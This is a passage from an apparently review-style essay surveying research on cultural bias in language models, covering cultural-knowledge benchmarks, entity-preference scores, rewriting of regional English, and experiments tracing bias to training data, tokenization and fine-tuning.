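In 2024, the tested models averaged 79 per cent on short questions about the United States in English and 12 per cent on questions about Ethiopia in Amharic. The largest gap for GPT-4, the best-performing model, was 57 percentage points.

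CulturalBench, also from 2024, has 1,227 questions about 45 regions, including Bangladesh, Zimbabwe and Peru. People wrote all the questions, and five others checked each one. In the easy format, the model picks the best of four options. In the hard format, it judges whether each option is true or false and must get all four right. People scored 92.6 per cent. GPT-4o's scores in the two formats differed by 27.3 points. A low error rate could produce a gap that large, because a model that judges each statement correctly 90 per cent of the time, with independent errors, will get all four right only 0.9⁴ = 66 per cent of the time.

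*SemEval-2026 Task 7* (Ousidhoum, Myung and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition that extended BLEnD to 17 more combinations of language and place. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, averaged 92.7 per cent on the new multiple-choice questions with a simple prompt, and the winning team reached 94.8 per cent with GPT-5 mini. Short answers were much harder. GPT-4.1 averaged 59.5 per cent, as did the best-ranked team, which used the newer GPT-5.2 and a search of regional documents. The table shows some of GPT-4.1's short-answer scores.

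| Place (local language) | Asked in the local language | Asked in English |
|---|---|---|
| France (French) | 78.6% | 67.4% |
| Japan (Japanese) | 66.4% | 54.0% |
| Egypt (Arabic) | 64.6% | 58.2% |
| Philippines (Tagalog) | 64.4% | 61.2% |
| Sweden (Swedish) | 61.6% | 59.0% |
| Ireland (Irish) | 41.0% | 60.0% |
| Morocco (Arabic) | 31.2% | 43.4% |

These scores do not simply follow each language's share of the web. Tagalog has about a hundredth of its proportional share of Common Crawl's pages, yet the model did slightly better in Tagalog than in Swedish. The model may have learned about Filipino life from the many Philippine pages in English. Egypt and Morocco share a written language, but their scores in Arabic differ by 33 points. The amount of text about a place probably matters as well as the amount in its language, though differences in scoring may also contribute.

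The format of the question matters even more. GPT-4.1 scored 84.9 per cent on Moroccan questions when they were multiple choice, but a model can often rule out answers from Japan or Bulgaria without being able to produce the Moroccan one.

On the original BLEnD questions, GPT-4.1 scored 80.2 per cent on those about the United States and 35.4 per cent on those about Ethiopia asked in Amharic. This 45-point gap is still large, though smaller than the 67-point gap in the 2024 averages, which included many weaker models.

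High scores on the original questions are hard to interpret because the answers have been public since 2024. The team that averaged 59.5 per cent on the new short questions scored 97.8 per cent on the original Amharic ones and 100 per cent on the original Chinese ones. Its system searched documents that may have contained the answers. Ousidhoum and colleagues also suspect that developers trained some recent models on the original questions.

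Even rewording a question can lower a model's score. In *The GaoYao Benchmark*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used a language model to reword BLEnD questions without changing the facts. GPT-5-chat scored 78.5 per cent on the original questions and 70.4 per cent on the reworded ones. Familiar wording may have helped the model on the original questions, but the new wording was also deliberately more complicated.

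Current models still seem to do worse on questions about daily life than on questions about subjects that reference works cover. *PUMA* (2026) tests models with pictures from Poland. Claude Fable 5 scored 85 on geography and the environment, 76 on history and culture, and 62 on contemporary life. The older Claude Opus 4.7 scored 62, 62 and 36 on the same topics. The lower scores on contemporary life fit the idea that people write less about ordinary habits, although those questions may have been harder.

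### Who writes the questions, and which answers count

Using the same templates everywhere makes countries easier to compare, but the questions suit some places better than others. A question about preschool snacks only makes sense where young children go to preschool. *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés* (2026) criticizes BLEnD for relying on generic translated questions and for naming the country, which gives the model a strong hint.

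Local people's responses suggest that the questions fit some places poorly. Myung and colleagues received an average of 1.9 "I don't know" responses per question in Northern Nigeria and 0.4 in South Korea. They left out questions that three or more people could not answer. This reduces the problem, but a low score for Northern Nigeria may still partly reflect questions that people there would not have thought to ask.

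Many questions also have several true answers. On average, only 3.16 of the five local people agreed on the most common one. Suppose one person in ten in some city eats idli for breakfast, and each of the five gives a single answer. The chance that none of them mentions idli is 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent, and in that case the test would count "idli" as an error even though thousands of residents eat it.

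Multiple choice is even stricter, because only the most popular answer counts. A model could get full marks by knowing each country's most common habits and nothing about its minorities. One of the top three teams in the multiple-choice competition told its model to favour nationally prominent norms over regional ones. This is a sensible strategy for the competition, but it would badly serve users whose region's norms differ from the national ones. These tests therefore provide little evidence about whether models know practices that only a minority follows.

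The same scoring can reward stereotypes. Under BLEnD's guidelines, question writers were to avoid stereotypical questions, such as who usually does the housework. But a stereotype may still be the most common answer to a neutral question, and a model can get that answer right without knowing anything else about the country.

Scoring software that requires an exact match introduces further errors, especially in languages whose words change form. When one team had people grade its system's Persian answers, the score was 18 points higher than the software's. Some of the apparent ignorance in the short-answer results therefore comes from scoring errors, and the size of this effect probably varies between languages.

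### Using knowledge when the context calls for it

Naous, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Having Beer after Prayer?*, built the CAMeL test from 628 Arabic sentences taken from posts on Twitter (now X), each with a gap. To fill the gaps, the researchers collected 20,368 Arab and Western entities, such as personal names, dishes, drinks and places of worship. The context calls for an Arab entity in 250 of the sentences and is neutral in the other 378.

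Their Cultural Bias Score compares every Western entity with every Arab entity of the same type. For a sentence *t* with *N* Arab entities *a* and *M* Western entities *b*, it is

CBS(*t*) = (number of pairs for which *P*(*b* | *t*) > *P*(*a* | *t*)) / (*N* × *M*),

where *P* is the probability that the model gives to an entity in the gap. The final score is the average over all sentences. Where only an Arab entity fits, an ideal model would score close to 0.

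The table gives a model's probabilities for two Arab dishes and three Western ones in two invented contexts, "My Arab cooking never fails, and today I made …" and "For our Eid lunch, my grandmother cooked …".

| Dish | Arab cooking | Eid lunch |
|---|---|---|
| Kabsa (Arab) | 8% | 4% |
| Maqluba (Arab) | 3% | 1% |
| Lasagne (Western) | 5% | 3% |
| Pizza (Western) | 2% | 5% |
| Pancakes (Western) | 1% | 2% |

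Each context has 2 × 3 = 6 pairs. In the first, a Western dish wins only once, when lasagne beats maqluba, so the score is 1/6, or 17 per cent. In the second, pizza beats both Arab dishes, and lasagne and pancakes each beat maqluba, so the score is 4/6, or 67 per cent. The model's Cultural Bias Score is the average, 42 per cent.

Naous and colleagues found scores of about 40 to 65 per cent in the Arab contexts. Models trained only on Arabic text also scored high, though most multilingual models scored higher. Scores were about as high in the Arab contexts as in the neutral ones, so the models made little use of the clues. In an Arab context, a score near 50 per cent shows that a model failed to adapt, but it does not by itself show a preference for Western entities, because a model that ranked the entities at random would get the same score.

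Placing a few Arab examples before the sentence lowered the score for most models. These models had evidently learned something about which entities belong together but did not apply it without the examples.

To look for a cause, Naous and colleagues trained a very simple model, which predicts a word from the previous three, on each of six Arabic text collections. The model trained on Arabic Wikipedia had the highest score, and those trained on local news and Twitter posts had the lowest. Many Arabic Wikipedia articles are about Western subjects, so adding text in a language does not necessarily add text about its speakers' lives.

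The score can differ greatly from what users see. If a model gave kabsa a probability of 90 per cent but ranked nine other Arab dishes below every Western dish, its Cultural Bias Score would be 90 per cent, even though nine answers in ten would be kabsa. The models in the study date from 2024 or earlier, so its figures do not describe current chatbots. Researchers have since built a successor, CAMeL-2, to investigate why models favour Western entities.

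Newer tests more closely resemble the way people use chatbots. In *CultureConverse* (2026), simulated users from 58 groups in East and Southeast Asia ask for practical help over several turns, and the model has to infer cultural constraints from partial information. Of 18 models, GPT-5 mini gave the best help. *CulturalMenuBench* (2026) tests culinary reasoning with pictures. GPT-5 scored 57.1 per cent at a high reasoning setting, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. When it was wrong, it chose a cuisine from the correct cultural family 17.9 per cent of the time, almost exactly the rate expected by chance.

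Some failures come from how a test defines its answers. The etiquette test NormAd-ETI asks whether someone's behaviour is acceptable and allows the answers "yes", "no" and "neutral". *When "Neutral" Means Irrelevant* (2026) found that this single answer combines two judgements: whether a norm applies and whether the behaviour conforms to it. When the two were scored separately, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna could tell them apart, but five small open models still confused them. A low score on "neutral" cases is therefore weak evidence that a strong model lacks cultural knowledge.

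Using the right names and dishes is also only part of fitting a culture. In *Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026), representatives of five African communities judged AI-generated illustrated stories. A story could include plausible local details and still fail because they seemed forced or the tone was wrong. AI judges did not consistently agree with the representatives, so local people need to check the results of automatically graded tests.

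### What models choose when nothing is specified

Naous and colleagues do not assume that an Arab default is always right in Arabic. An Arabic speaker who lives abroad may prefer suggestions that suit the local culture. Defaults can also lean towards non-Western cultures. A study that asked models open questions found that their answers leaned towards Japan.

Other researchers study how varied a model's default answers are. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 26,070 open-ended queries from real conversations with a chatbot and studied more than 70 models. To measure repetition, they had each model answer a sample of 100 queries 50 times each. Software converted every answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and the researchers calculated how similar the lists were. Identical answers score 1, and answers on unrelated subjects score close to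 0.

When a model answered the same query more than once, its answers had an average similarity above 0.8 for 79 per cent of model and query combinations. Jiang and colleagues call the similarity between different models' answers "inter-model homogeneity", and average scores for pairs of models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which have different developers, both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" when describing a phone case. Two models from the Qwen family produced exactly the same motto for a page about success and wealth.

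These numbers seem high partly because all the answers respond to the same request. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) measured the similarity between answers with different ideas, such as a metaphor that compares time to a river and one that compares it to a thief. The median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 per cent of pairs scored above 0.8, depending on how different ideas were identified. In the original study, 61 per cent of pairs scored above 0.8 even with a setting meant to increase variety. Some convergence remains after accounting for the shared request, but much less than a comparison with unrelated answers would suggest.

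The answers give clearer evidence of repetition than the similarity scores. Jiang and colleagues illustrated their result with metaphors for time, which they said fell into two groups, rivers and weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues labelled the metaphors in 2,150 answers from 43 of the original study's models, and found a river in 90.2 per cent of the answers and weaving in only 3.3 per cent. A river appeared in 80.5 per cent of 750 answers from 15 newer models. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, so other topics may produce less repetition.

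Neither study shows that models are less varied than people. The river is one of the oldest metaphors for time, and people might use it nearly as often as models do. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers to three prompts but suspected that most of the submissions came from AI, so they did not use them as a comparison.

Even a proven loss of variety would not necessarily be a cultural bias, because a model that always suggested idli for breakfast would be repetitive without favoring Western culture. To detect such favoritism, researchers would have to record which culture each answer came from and compare each culture's share of the answers with a stated standard. *Artificial Hivemind* did not do this, and all its queries came from conversations in English. Its results are more relevant to the idea of lock-in, because a user who switches chatbots for a second opinion may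 get much the same answer.

The study also had 25 people rate each example and compared their ratings with those of reward models and AI judges. The two sets of ratings matched less well where personal tastes differed. Scores from reward models and AI judges may therefore be a poor guide for training models on questions that have no single right answer.

### Rewriting regional English

When a model rewrites a person's text, researchers can compare the result with the original to see what changed. Navneet, Chandra and Zhang (2026), in *When AI Writes, Whose Voice Remains?*, studied the loss of features that mark a text as Indian, Singaporean or Nigerian English. For example, a model may change "Kindly do the needful" to "Please complete the task", which asks for the same thing but loses a familiar Indian idiom and a respectful form of request.

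They compiled a list of 108 such markers and searched for them in 1,490 texts, including 539 American ones for comparison. Five open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters rewrote every text under three instructions. The researchers counted how many markers were missing from each rewrite. If an email had three markers and the rewrite kept one, the erasure rate was 67 per cent.

When told to make the text "more professional" and grammatically correct, the models removed 53.1 per cent of the markers. They removed 71.5 per cent of markers of politeness or social position, such as "Respected sir", 56.3 per cent of grammatical features, such as "discuss about", and 37.1 per cent of distinctive words and phrases.

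The study's headline figure, an average erasure rate of 10.26 per cent, is far lower because it covers all three instructions and averages over texts instead of markers. The researchers write that they left out texts without markers, but their statistics cover all 1,490 texts, which contained only 624 markers in total. The average therefore appears to include many texts without markers, each counted as having an erasure rate of zero. The 53.1 per cent figure is a better guide to what happens to a marker.

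Part of the loss depends on how the request is worded. Telling the models to preserve the writer's cultural voice and regional expressions lowered the average rate from 11.6 to 8.2 per cent. The rate also varied by model, from 3.5 per cent for Qwen3-8B to 20.5 per cent for Mistral-7B. But Qwen3-8B's rewrites were also the least similar in meaning to the originals, so its low rate does not mean it edited best.

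No speakers of the three varieties judged the rewrites, and some may have wanted the more international wording. The sources also included emails from the American company Enron and from Hillary Clinton's archive, where a word like "kindly" may not come from an Indian writer. Most importantly, Navneet and colleagues give no erasure rate for distinctively American expressions. A model asked to sound professional might also delete "hey guys" or "touch base". The results therefore show that small models often remove regional features from English, but not that they treat Indian, Singaporean or Nigerian writers worse than American ones.

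## Studies that trace bias to data and training stages

Some researchers look for the cause of cultural bias by checking whether models do worse where text is scarcer. Others compare a model before and after one stage of training. The most direct method is to change the training data, keep everything else the same, and see whether the model's answers change.

### Websites and national values

Kazemi and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o reproduce a country's values more accurately when its language has more websites. They used 94 World Values Survey questions and 21 country-language pairs. They asked each question in the pair's language and told the models to answer as a citizen of the country. They counted an answer as an error if it differed from the survey average by at least 50%.

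They then compared each pair's error rate with the logarithm of the number of websites in the language. The number of websites accounted for 72 per cent of the variation in error rates across the 21 pairs for GPT-4 Turbo, and 44 per cent for GPT-4o.

The scoring rule may exaggerate the relationship between errors and how few websites a language has. On a scale from 1 to 10, an answer of 3 is an error if the national average is 2, but an answer of 5 is acceptable if the average is 8. Many of the survey's ethical questions ask whether something is justifiable, and people who disapprove choose low numbers, so the rule is stricter for countries where disapproval is common. If those countries also tend to have few websites, the rule alone would produce some correlation. Ethical values were one of only three topics, out of 11, on which errors were clearly more common for languages with few websites.

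The result also depends on which languages are included. It weakened when Kazemi and colleagues removed English, Spanish and Portuguese, which are spoken in many countries. They had already excluded Mandarin because of missing questions and differences in translation, and its error rate was unusually high.

Countries with few websites differ from others in many ways besides the amount of text. The models' answers were furthest from the survey responses in countries such as Nigeria, Zimbabwe, Ethiopia and Tajikistan, and Freedom House rates the last three "not free". Kazemi and colleagues point out that web pages written under censorship may not reflect what people tell an interviewer in private.

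The weaker correlation for GPT-4o suggests that a developer can weaken the link between web text and accuracy, perhaps by adding data. But GPT-4o made more errors than GPT-4 Turbo in languages with many websites, especially in American English.

### Questions that leave the country open

Kazemi and colleagues named a country in every prompt, so they could not see which countries a model chooses by itself. Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados (2026), in *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?*, left the place blank in each prompt and told the model to pick one. Their dataset, Culture-Related Open Questions (CROQ), has 1,320 questions on 66 subjects, such as traditional dances and the values that shape family life. The researchers translated the questions into 24 languages and put them to eight models, including GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek V3.2.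 A separate model extracted the countries from each answer. In a manual check of 264 items, its extractions were right 98 per cent of the time.

Most references were to countries where the language of the question is official, with the share ranging from 43 per cent for Command R to 78 per cent for GPT-4o mini. This is not obviously a bias, since someone who asks in Amharic about family life probably wants to hear about Ethiopia.

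The models' other choices are harder to justify. Among countries where the language is not official, Japan came first for five of the eight models and the United States for two, and they tied for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Even in English, the models referred to Japan 2,893 times and to the United States 2,028 times.

The amount of Japanese text cannot explain this. Japanese made up 5.2 per cent of the pages in the Common Crawl release the researchers used, less than German (6.0 per cent) or Russian (6.1 per cent). Yet across the 24 languages, Japan averaged 577 references per language, compared with 92 for Germany and 33 for Russia. People writing in other languages may often use Japan as an example of a distinctive culture, and models may have learned that habit, but the study did not test this.

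The models tended to name more countries in languages with more text. Fernandez de Landa and colleagues ranked the 24 languages by their share of Common Crawl and by the average number of different countries a model named. The rank correlation was 0.843, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The table shows some of the languages.

| Language of the question | Share of Common Crawl | References to countries where it is official | Countries named per model |
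|---|---|---|---|
| English | 44.8% | 31% | 157 |
| Russian | 6.1% | 36% | 146 |
| Arabic | 0.65% | 69% | 108 |
| Hindi | 0.19% | 70% | 56 |
| Catalan | 0.17% | 72% | 121 |
| Amharic | 0.003% | 77% | 38 |

Hindi and Catalan have almost the same share of the crawl, but the models named more than twice as many countries in Catalan, so some other factor must matter. Catalan closely resembles Spanish and French, so models may draw on what they learned from those languages. The count also depends on how often a model gives a usable answer. In Hausa, the extraction model found no place in about 31 per cent of the answers, which left fewer chances for a country to appear.

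### Before and after fine-tuning

Fernandez de Landa and colleagues compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions to find out when in training the concentration on a few countries begins. They could also test the OLMo models straight after supervised fine-tuning, because the developers of those models publish intermediate versions.

They counted the countries each version named and calculated the normalized entropy, a score from 0 to 1 for how evenly the references were spread. If a model names four countries 25 times each, the score is 1. If it names one of them 97 times and the other three once each, the score is 0.12, although it still names four countries.

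| Model | Normalized entropy: base, fine-tuned, final | Countries named: base, fine-tuned, final |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.84, 0.63, 0.64 | 102, 151, 158 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 0.77, 0.65, 0.71 | 88, 151, 161 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.74, 0.66, 0.64 | 114, 145, 124 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 0.74, 0.66, 0.68 | 114, 121, 127 |

After fine-tuning, OLMo-2-7B named 49 more countries, but it also named a few countries much more often, mainly the United States and Japan. Entropy fell in all four models at this stage. Typicality bias among raters cannot have caused the fall, because preference training had not yet begun.

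The entropy scores can still be misleading because researchers usually normalize entropy by dividing it by the logarithm of the number of options that appear. A model that starts to mention 50 more countries once each can then get a lower score, even though its answers have become slightly more varied. If Fernandez de Landa and colleagues used this method, raising the number of countries to the power of the score gives the number of equally common countries that would produce the same spread. For OLMo-2-7B, this number falls from about 49 to 24 at fine-tuning, so its answers do become less varied. For OLMo-2-32B, it falls from 31 to 26 and then rises to 37, so the finished model's references are more varied than the base model's.

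Gemma-2-9B is also an exception, as its entropy rose slightly after instruction tuning, from 0.70 to 0.71. The number of countries named increased after instruction tuning in OLMo-2-7B but fell in two of the three Qwen 2.5 models.

The comparison was entirely in English, the language in which models name the most countries. The researchers also had to reword the prompts as sentences to complete, because base models do not reliably answer questions, and this wording may affect which countries come up. There is good evidence that supervised fine-tuning narrowed the OLMo models' choices in English, but the comparison does not show which fine-tuning examples caused this or why the answers moved towards Japan.

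### When the writing system gets in the way

A model can also do badly on a culture for reasons largely unrelated to how much text it was trained on. *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models* (Naous and Xu, 2025) introduces CAMeL-2, a set of 58,086 Arab and Western names, dishes, places and other entities in Arabic and English. In one test, the model has to pick out the entity mentioned in a short passage. The table shows the accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B.

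| Type of entity | Arab, in Arabic | Western, in Arabic | Arab, in English | Western, in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 80.7% | 95.6% | 98.6% | 99.9% |
| Women's names | 63.4% | 77.4% | 99.9% | 99.1% |
| Sports clubs | 68.6% | 79.0% | 92.8% | 96.0% |
| Food | 84.1% | 84.7% | 95.8% | 98.2% |

For places, the gap between Western and Arab entities was 15 percentage points in Arabic and about 1 point in English. The model could evidently recognise most Arab places in English, but often failed to do so in Arabic. The gap varied by type of entity and was small for food.

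Scarce data does not seem to be the whole explanation, because models were not most accurate on the entities that appeared most often in their training text. Developers rarely publish that text, so Naous and Xu estimated the frequencies from mC4, a multilingual collection taken from Common Crawl. Accuracy was often low for very rare entities and highest for those that appeared between about 1,000 and 100,000 times. It dropped for entities that appeared more than a million times, much more steeply in Arabic than in English.

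This is partly because many Arabic names are also ordinary words. The name of the rice dish maqluba also means "flipped", so a count of a million for that spelling may include many sentences about something turned upside down. "Lasagne" written in Arabic letters has only one meaning, so a model can recognise the dish in almost any sentence. Models with about 70 billion parameters barely reached 70 per cent accuracy on frequent Arab place names that are also ordinary words, while most of them reached nearly 90 per cent on other frequent Arab place names.

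An Arabic spelling can have further meanings in other languages that use the Arabic script. Ouazzane, a town in Morocco, is spelled the same as the Persian word for "weight". A multilingual model is trained on both Persian and Arabic text, so its training data contains this spelling in many sentences that have nothing to do with Morocco. Accuracy was lower for Arab entities whose spellings were more common in Persian, Urdu and similar languages, especially for places and food.

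The way software splits text into tokens can make the ambiguity worse:

1. A common method starts with single characters and finds the pair that most often occurs side by side.
2. It merges that pair into one token, then repeats the process until it has a vocabulary of a chosen size.
3. A very frequent word ends up as a single token, while a rarer name remains in several pieces.
4. The model starts with the same internal numbers for "flipped" and for the dish, because both are the same token. It must work out the meaning entirely from the surrounding words.
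5. A name in several pieces is easier to recognise, because that sequence of pieces may seldom occur except in the name.

Naous and Xu found the lowest accuracy on place names that were single tokens and also ordinary words. A larger vocabulary turns more words into single tokens, and models with very large Arabic vocabularies did worse on such names than models with medium-sized ones. This comparison is weaker evidence because the models also differed in other ways. A direct test would be to train the same model twice with different vocabularies.

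Ambiguity explains why a model fails to recognise a name, but not necessarily why it prefers Western things. Naous and Xu also measured that preference with the Cultural Bias Score, which was lower in English than in Arabic for nearly every type of entity. But the models had trouble with food and drink in both languages, and an ambiguous Arabic word cannot explain why a model favours Western dishes in an English sentence about Arab cooking.

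These results make comparisons between languages harder to interpret. *Through the Prism of Culture* (2025) reports that models usually did worse on questions about Indian subcultures when the questions were in regional languages rather than English, and attributes this to a shortage of text in those languages. That may be right, but ambiguous words and poor tokenization could produce the same pattern.

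### Models from China and India

*Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared the survey answers of ten Chinese and ten American models with those of thousands of people from the two countries. If a model's values came mainly from its developers' country, the Chinese models should answer more like Chinese people than the American models do. The survey included a questionnaire on moral values and 19 WVS questions on whether actions such as divorce and euthanasia are justifiable. Each model answered every question 20 times.

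All the models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. On the WVS questions, their similarity to Americans exceeded their similarity to Chinese people by 0.30 on average, on a scale from −1 to 1. The gap was nearly as large for Chinese models (0.29) as for American ones (about 0.32). Asking in Chinese, or telling the model that it was Chinese, reduced the gap only slightly.

The moral questionnaire is weaker evidence because it barely distinguishes Chinese from American respondents. The average Chinese answers were slightly closer to individual Americans' answers than to individual Chinese people's. Even so, Haslett and colleagues found that every model's answers leaned towards the Americans' by substantially more than the Chinese average did.

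Results from other comparisons are less uniform. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025) reports that five of eight models were closest to the United States, and that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were the furthest from China. But Llama 3.1 and GPT-4, both American, were close to Iran. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) found that DeepSeek, like American models, showed low acceptance of hierarchy, while Qwen, another Chinese model, matched Chinese values closely on every dimension measured. A model's country of origin therefore seems to predict its values poorly. The reason is unclear, because Chinese and American developers may use much of the same English text and similar methods of later training.

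Some Indian developers take a published foreign model and train it further on Indian languages, which allows a more controlled comparison. *Fluent but Foreign* (Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues, 2025) tested four such models and the models they were built from on multiple-choice questions from CulturalBench, 46 of them about India and 20 about the United States.

| Original model | Indian model | Questions about India: before, after | Questions about the US: before, after |
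|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Gajendra | 57%, 45% | 69%, 59% |
| Llama 2 7B | Airavata | 57%, 52% | 69%, 70% |
| Gemma 7B | Aryabhatta | 50%, 53% | 82%, 74% |
| Mistral 3.1 24B | Sarvam-M | 81%, 79% | 92%, 87% |

Only Aryabhatta improved on questions about India. With 46 questions, a change of 2 points amounts to one question, so the scores of Sarvam-M and Aryabhatta barely changed. Agarwal and colleagues asked each question 120 times, which makes the score for each question more precise but does not add questions. Gajendra's 12-point fall is large enough to suggest that further training can displace knowledge the original model had.

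When the prompt named no country, every Indian model was farther from India than the United States was on the cultural map built from the WVS. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to a lack of text about Indian life, especially in pretraining. Their results only indirectly support a lack of such text as the cause. Further training on Indian languages did not reliably teach a model about India, but the study did not train any model on a better collection of text.

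### Pretraining on chosen text

Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *MAPLE*, trained models from scratch to control the data used for each one. They used English-language news from Africa, America, Asia and Europe, which varied the region while keeping the language the same. Each model was trained on news from one, three or all four continents. The main set of 33 models had 500 million or 1 billion parameters, and each model in the comparison between one continent and four was trained on 41.9 billion tokens.

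Models trained on one continent were better at predicting news from that continent than from the others. Leaving a continent out of a four-continent training mixture made the model worse at predicting news from there. This is direct evidence that missing text about a place causes a gap, even when the model has plenty of text in the right language. Because the study measured how well models predict news articles, it does not show how large the gap would be on questions about customs or values.

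The researchers also trained some models with labels in front of each article giving its web address, country and continent. The labels improved prediction, and the web address alone provided most of the benefit. But the labels could not make up for a continent missing from the training data.

Labels did help a little when a model had to choose between facts that are true in different places. For example, the school year starts in September in the United States but not in Australia. Mukherjee and colleagues wrote 1,700 pairs of such questions, giving the place only in the surrounding prompt, and counted how often the model shifted towards the right answer for each place.

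| Size of model | Place named only in the prompt | Also labelled in training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 6.0% | 7.8% |
| 3 billion parameters | 21.4% | 24.1% |

The larger model did much better with or without the labels, so size had a greater effect than labelling. Even so, the best model shifted correctly for only about a quarter of the pairs. Some of these failures may come from missing knowledge, which would not be surprising in models this small. Others may resemble the errors in cultural knowledge tests where a model has learned a fact but does not use it in the right context.

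In a second experiment, the same researchers varied the language instead of the place. For *Double Trouble*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) trained 40 small models, each with 310 million parameters, on English alone or on English and one of eight other languages. They examined how the models represented 1,000 English concepts internally. For example, they measured where "wedding dress" fell on a line between "red" and "white".

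Adding a second language to the training data changed how models organised English concepts by more than the random differences between separate English-only runs. This remained true when the bilingual and English-only models were trained on the same amount of English, and also when their English documents did not overlap. But the direction of the change varied by language, and Mukherjee and colleagues did not test whether it affected what the models wrote. They also ran each combination of languages and training conditions only once, so the result for any single language is uncertain.

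### Changing the data used in later training

Later training takes less compute to test, because researchers can start from an existing base model. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the same base models on two popular datasets, WildChat, which contains real conversations with chatbots, and Alpaca, which contains synthetic tasks and answers. They then asked the models 550 questions on 11 contested topics, such as immigration and abortion, and had GPT-4o classify each answer as supporting, opposing or neutral.

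The same model took different positions depending on which of the two datasets it was trained on. On immigration, WildChat raised the share of neutral answers from a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first tenth of training. Alpaca hardly changed the neutral share but raised support by 15 points. Bhatia and colleagues suggest that WildChat made models more neutral because its answers came from GPT-3.5, which often avoided taking sides. If so, the models learned GPT-3.5's policy from text that looks like ordinary conversation.

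Preference training usually changed these positions less. In a standard dataset, the answer raters preferred and the one they rejected often expressed nearly the same values, so the model could learn little about values from the choice. When Bhatia and colleagues built pairs whose values clearly differed, preference training did change the model's positions.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, controlled the balance of opinions directly. They took American survey questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, had different majority answers. They then built 11 sets of training examples, in which between 0 and 100 per cent of the answers came from the first group, and used them to train three base models. The result was an agreement score:

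agreement = *n*₁ / (*n*₁ + *n*₂),

where *n*₁ is the number of questions on which the model gave the first group's majority answer, and *n*₂ is the number on which it gave the second group's. If 70 per cent of the examples represent the first group and the model's score is 0.85, training has amplified the imbalance by 0.15.

All the training methods tested amplified the imbalance on questions the examples covered. This happened even when the model's full probabilities were used, so the effect did not come only from always choosing the most likely answer. On questions the examples did not cover, the model still moved towards the larger group, but by less.

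Supervised fine-tuning alone, and training sequences that ended with direct preference optimization, amplified the imbalance most. Sequences that ended with group relative policy optimization (GRPO) amplified it least. GRPO samples several answers to a question and rewards those that score better than the rest. Once nearly all the samples are the same, their scores barely differ, which may be why GRPO stops amplifying the imbalance. Letting a model reason before it answered also kept its score much closer to the proportions in the data.

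The experiment also tested how hard a preference is to remove, which is relevant to the claim that models resist minority views. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on roughly balanced examples returned every model to equal agreement, however one-sided it had been. Direct preference optimization left more of the old preference in place, and a strongly one-sided model needed a clear majority of opposing examples to return to balance. Some training sequences that included GRPO could not restore balance with any mixture of examples. The method that amplified preferences least could therefore also be harder to reverse.

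A preference could even spread through training text that contains no opinions. Liu and colleagues trained smaller models on output that teacher models with learned preferences had produced for other tasks. The smaller models acquired the preferences too, although the output contained no political opinions for an auditor to find.

These experiments used groups defined by political party, education and religion in the United States, not national cultures. The mechanism could plausibly apply to culture too, because the training procedure does not depend on what the groups are. But real fine-tuning data consist mostly of ordinary tasks, so opinions about family or religion would make up a much smaller share than in the experiments.

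The kind of later training can affect whether a model keeps a value, even if that training contains no opposing values. *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) reports that training for helpfulness weakened compassion for animals, which researchers had instilled in an extra stage after pretraining, while training on programming tasks preserved it. A developer who added cultural material at the same stage would need to check whether its effect survived later training.

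### Which cause explains which bias

Missing data best explains gaps in a model's knowledge. The experiment that left whole continents out of the training data shows this effect directly. Every article was in English, so counting languages is not enough to tell whether training data is representative.

The structure of a written language explains a narrower set of failures, such as a model recognising an Arab place in English but not in Arabic. More web text would probably do little to improve recognition of the most frequent ambiguous names, because training data already contains those spellings millions of times. Better tokenization, or examples that make the meaning clear, would be more relevant remedies.

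Experiments most strongly support later training as a cause of changes in stated opinions, and the OLMo comparison suggests that it also narrows the choice of countries. Later training might also explain why Chinese and American models give similar answers to values surveys, if their developers use similar examples or each other's output. To test this, researchers would need to train otherwise identical base models on text from different countries and survey them before and after the same fine-tuning. None of these studies did this, so the tilt towards Western values has several plausible causes, and how much each contributes remains unmeasured.

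## Experiments on confirmation bias in models, and whether models can reach new ideas

The last of the claim's four links is that a finished model resists new understandings. Confirmatory testing could cause this resistance, because a model that looks only for evidence supporting its first guess will rarely learn that the guess is wrong. Psychologists have long used a simple number game to study this habit in people, and researchers now use the same game to test language models.

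### Wason's 2-4-6 task

In 1960, the psychologist Peter Wason showed 29 people the numbers 2, 4 and 6 and told them that the numbers followed a hidden rule. To find the rule, they proposed other sets of three numbers, and he told them whether each set fitted. The rule was that the numbers increase. People tended to guess something narrower, such as even numbers that go up by two, and then propose a set like 8, 10, 12. That set fits both the guess and the real rule, so a "yes" didn't show which was right. Proposing 1, 2, 3 would have been more useful, because the "yes" would have shown that the guess was wrong.

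In Wason's experiment, six of the 29 people announced the right rule on their first try, and 21 found it eventually, according to *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026). Wason found that people who were right the first time averaged 1.79 tests that contradicted their current guess for every test that fitted it, compared with 0.24 for those who were wrong the first time.

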